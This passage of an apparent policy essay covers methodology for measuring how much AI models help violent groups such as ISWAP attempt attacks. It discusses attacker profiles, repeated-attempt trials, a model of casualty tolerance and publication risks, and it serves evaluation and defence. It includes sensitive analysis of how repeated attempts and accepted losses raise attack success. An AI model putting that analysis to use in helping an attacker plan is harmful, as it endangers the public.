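*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compares how twelve AI developers describe the attackers they worry about. Magic gives an unusually precise description of a cyberattacker, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other developers write "well-resourced" without explaining what that means, and a few describe no attacker.

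Zhang wants developers to specify six things before they test a model: the attacker's skill with AI, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang does not include casualty tolerance, but notes that large organisations can keep operating after failures and that patient attackers can learn from them.

The scheme allows for new attributes, so evaluators could add one for losses. A group like ISWAP would need at least two values, because losing riders would harm it less than losing bomb-makers. Nobody knows the right values, so it makes sense to test a range.

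Evaluators also have to choose a baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack with help from either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. That comparison is useful to a developer who wants to know whether one more model adds to the danger, but it can't show what either model would add for a group that already has human trainers. To find that out, a trial could give some participants a human coach and no AI.

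### First attempts and later ones

AI evaluators often score a model by whether it solves a task at least once in a set number of tries. "Pass@5" allows five tries and "pass@100" allows a hundred. Zhang asks which better matches the time and money a given attacker has. Evaluators also have to choose how many tries to allow when they test people.

A trial that records only success or failure can reveal very little if the task is hard. In the Beam trial, experts graded each plan on 14 weighted indicators, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Some of them may have been one correction away from a better score, while others may have had no idea what they were doing.

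Suppose AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 10%. If ten people with AI make one attempt each, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail, which would make the AI look useless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial with one attempt per person would need about 160 people in each group. If everyone could make up to 20 attempts, about 15 people per group would be enough. The total number of attempts would be similar, so the benefit is mostly that fewer people need to be recruited.

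Hong and colleagues already allowed unlimited attempts, counted them, and plotted the share of participants who had succeeded by each day of the trial. An evaluator could plot the same results against the number of failures instead of days to show how many people succeed within five or twenty failures.

Participants should also continue after their first success, because a capability has to be reliable. Hong and colleagues required three good results in a row for one of their tasks.

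### Practice, follow-up questions and teams

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have tested whether AI helps people improve a plan as well as write one (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They set the type of participant, the kind of attack and the threshold for meaningful uplift in advance. Non-experts then wrote attack plans, and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons.

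One set of participants planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This is closer to trial and error than a single session, but nobody tried to carry out a plan between the two days, so the participants had no failure to learn from.

Everyone who returned on the second day also had AI. Some of the improvement may have come from having another day to work on the plan. A trial of repeated attempts needs a comparison group that gets the same extra practice without AI, or its estimate of uplift will include the benefits of practice.

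Taking the AI away from some participants once practice begins would also help. If they do as well as those who keep it, the AI mainly provided the head start described in premise 1. If they do worse, its answers about failures also mattered.

Long trials are more realistic, but the models they test go out of date. Zhang cites data on 272 terrorism cases in the United States, in which planning took at least 286 days in the slowest quarter. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues lasted eight weeks, and two important new models came out before it ended. Kelly and colleagues recommend using one version of the model throughout a trial, but in a nine-month trial that version would be old by the end. A short task that people can repeat several times a day would avoid much of this problem, though it would be a poor guide to work that takes months.

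Zhang suggests testing organised attackers over several sessions in which team members divide the work. A team modelled on ISWAP would have one specialist who consults the AI, while the others attempt the task and report back. Evaluators could compare it with teams in which everyone can ask the AI questions, to measure how much help gets lost when people pass messages through a specialist.

Trials of teams cost more because they need more participants. Team members influence one another, so Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to randomise by the groups within which influence spreads, which here means assigning whole teams to have AI or not. If the 153 people in the laboratory trial had worked in fives, Hong and colleagues would have had only about 30 teams to compare, or about 15 with AI and 15 without.

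### What one result means for different groups

If every attempt has the same chance of success, $p$, the average number of failures before the first success is:

$$F = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Help that raises the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 10% reduces $F$, the average number of failures before the first success, from 49 to 9.

A group that can bear 9 failures but not 49 gains the most, because the help brings success within its reach. A group that can't bear even 9 will probably fail with or without help, and one that can bear many more than 49 will probably succeed either way.

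These are averages, and some groups will be lucky. The table gives the chances for groups that give up after a fixed number of failures.

| Gives up after | Success without help | Success with help | Gain in percentage points | Failures avoided on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 6% | 27% | 21 | 0.4 |
| 9 failures | 17% | 61% | 45 | 3 |
| 20 failures | 33% | 88% | 55 | 8 |
| 49 failures | 63% | over 99% | 37 | 22 |
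| 200 failures | 98% | almost 100% | 2 | 39 |

The help is identical in every row, but the uplift depends on how many failures a group can bear. A trial that finds an improvement from 2% to 10% per attempt therefore gives no single figure for uplift. The group that gives up after 20 failures mainly gains a much better chance of success. The group that can bear 200 gains almost no extra success but avoids 39 failures, which means 13 fewer deaths if one failure in three kills somebody.

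A yes-or-no result would miss nearly all of the benefit to the most tolerant group. Those 13 people could go on to fight, so avoiding their loss also matters to the group's enemies. Evaluators should report the time saved and losses avoided alongside the success rate.

This would fit existing advice on reporting. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. Kelly and colleagues prefer estimating the size of an effect to judging whether it exists. They treat a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and AI system.

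*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that researchers derive their measure of uplift from an explicit but abstract model of the risk. It also notes that regulators and designers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from these studies. A curve showing success and losses at different levels of tolerance would be more useful to them than a pass mark.

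### How reckless a group should evaluators imagine?

A group with unlimited attempts can eventually do almost anything possible. An evaluator could make any model look dangerous by assuming a group that never gives up, or safe by assuming one that stops after the first accident.

Reporting the whole curve makes the choice of cutoff visible and lets readers look at the number of failures they think a group would tolerate, whether that is 20 or some other number. The curve should stop at the largest number of attempts participants made. If that was 20, the trial can't show what would happen on the 200th attempt, because by then people might have learned a great deal, become discouraged or kept repeating the same mistake.

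Attempts also take time. At one a week, 200 attempts would take nearly four years, and a group that practises for that long may attract informers or an air strike. Evaluators should therefore report how long each attempt takes as well as the number of failures.

### Losses that hurt nobody

Researchers can't put participants in danger, but they can simulate losses in a harmless task. For example, teams could try to jump a remote-controlled car across a gap between two tables, with or without a chatbot's help. After some crashes, chosen at random, a beginner would replace the driver, who would have to leave without explaining what went wrong. Teammates could still describe what they saw.

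If later drivers learned faster than the first, the team would have retained some lessons from its losses, as premise 4 requires. Evaluators could give some teams five drivers and others twenty, and compare how much the chatbot helped each. They could also vary how often a crash removes the driver, to separate the effect of failing from the effect of losing the person who failed.

Tests could also impose limited financial penalties. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and promised that anyone who withdrew would still be paid for their time. An ethics board would probably object less to reducing the bonus than to docking hourly pay.

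A test with a toy car leaves out most of what makes the real situation terrible. The drivers aren't afraid of dying, no commander is forcing them to continue, and they have little reason to hide a mistake or run away. Someone who can lose only $20 may also take risks that a motorcyclist would refuse. Steering by remote control doesn't require a rider's balance.

Such a trial could show how losses interrupt learning at a level of tolerance the researchers choose, but not how many deaths a real group would accept.

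### What to publish

A detailed account of how AI helped people do something harmful could help future attackers. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing their results, and the board authorised publication. Zhang proposes a public registry that lists the attackers each test assumes and the test's results, with dangerous details removed. In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) recommends regular red-teaming exercises on terrorism that produce both public and private evaluations.

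Evaluators could publish the full curve for a harmless task, such as one involving toy cars, because a violent group would learn little from it. For a sensitive task, they could publish the overall effect and withhold the questions, the answers and the steps at which the AI helped most.

A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check results they can't see. Zhang makes this point about existing evaluations, which are often opaque. Independent reviewers with access to the private version could reduce the problem, but everyone else would still have to trust the reviewers.

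### The most destructive weapons

Casualty tolerance may matter least for the weapons that AI companies test for most. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the hardest stage of an attack limits the chance of completing it, and identifies physical and tacit-knowledge barriers as the current limits for biological weapons.

Suppose a project has four stages with a 90% chance of success each and a fifth with a 1% chance. The whole project has about a 0.7% chance of succeeding. If AI made the first four stages certain to succeed, that chance would rise only to 1%.

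More attempts would help if success at the fifth stage depended on luck or practice. Willingness to lose people might also let a group skip safety precautions, but it wouldn't supply a missing material or reveal which step had failed without visible signs.

For these weapons, evaluators should probably spend their limited money on testing whether AI helps with the hardest stage. Trials with simulated losses are better suited to conventional skills that people can practise quickly and whose failures they can see, such as riding, driving and flying drones.

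### Evidence about real groups

Evaluators need better information about violent groups to choose realistic values for attempts, time and losses. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a centre where officials and company representatives would share threat information. The centre would combine intelligence with company data, run classified tests of AI models and judge whether publishing particular findings would be dangerous.

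Companies would supply patterns of suspicious behaviour and high-risk prompts and outputs, but not logs that identify users. Firewalls would stop the government from using the shared threat data to punish companies. The centre could also produce versions of its findings at lower classification levels, which might give evaluators enough information to design a test without revealing the centre's sources.

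Hersman would start with biological risks because there is relative consensus that they are coming. The practical help that Boko Haram's former members described would come later, though Hersman thinks this is mostly what terrorists get from AI now. The centre would also rely on a small number of cleared Americans, at least at first, while much of the evidence about ISWAP is in Nigeria.

Other proposals might produce that evidence sooner. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has proposed an international effort to map how people actually misuse AI, brief governments and AI safety institutes, and include countries under-represented in existing arrangements. It planned to produce its first mapping report by November 2026. Heath suggests a system for collecting, checking and distributing intelligence on terrorists' use of AI, possibly within the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry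 coalition.

A rider who dies in a practice ditch is unlikely to appear in an incident report about AI. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting, or formal notice to an authority, from the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. Researchers who interview former fighters are more likely to hear of deaths in training, and they could ask how many riders began the training, how many jumps each made and whether the next group lost fewer riders.
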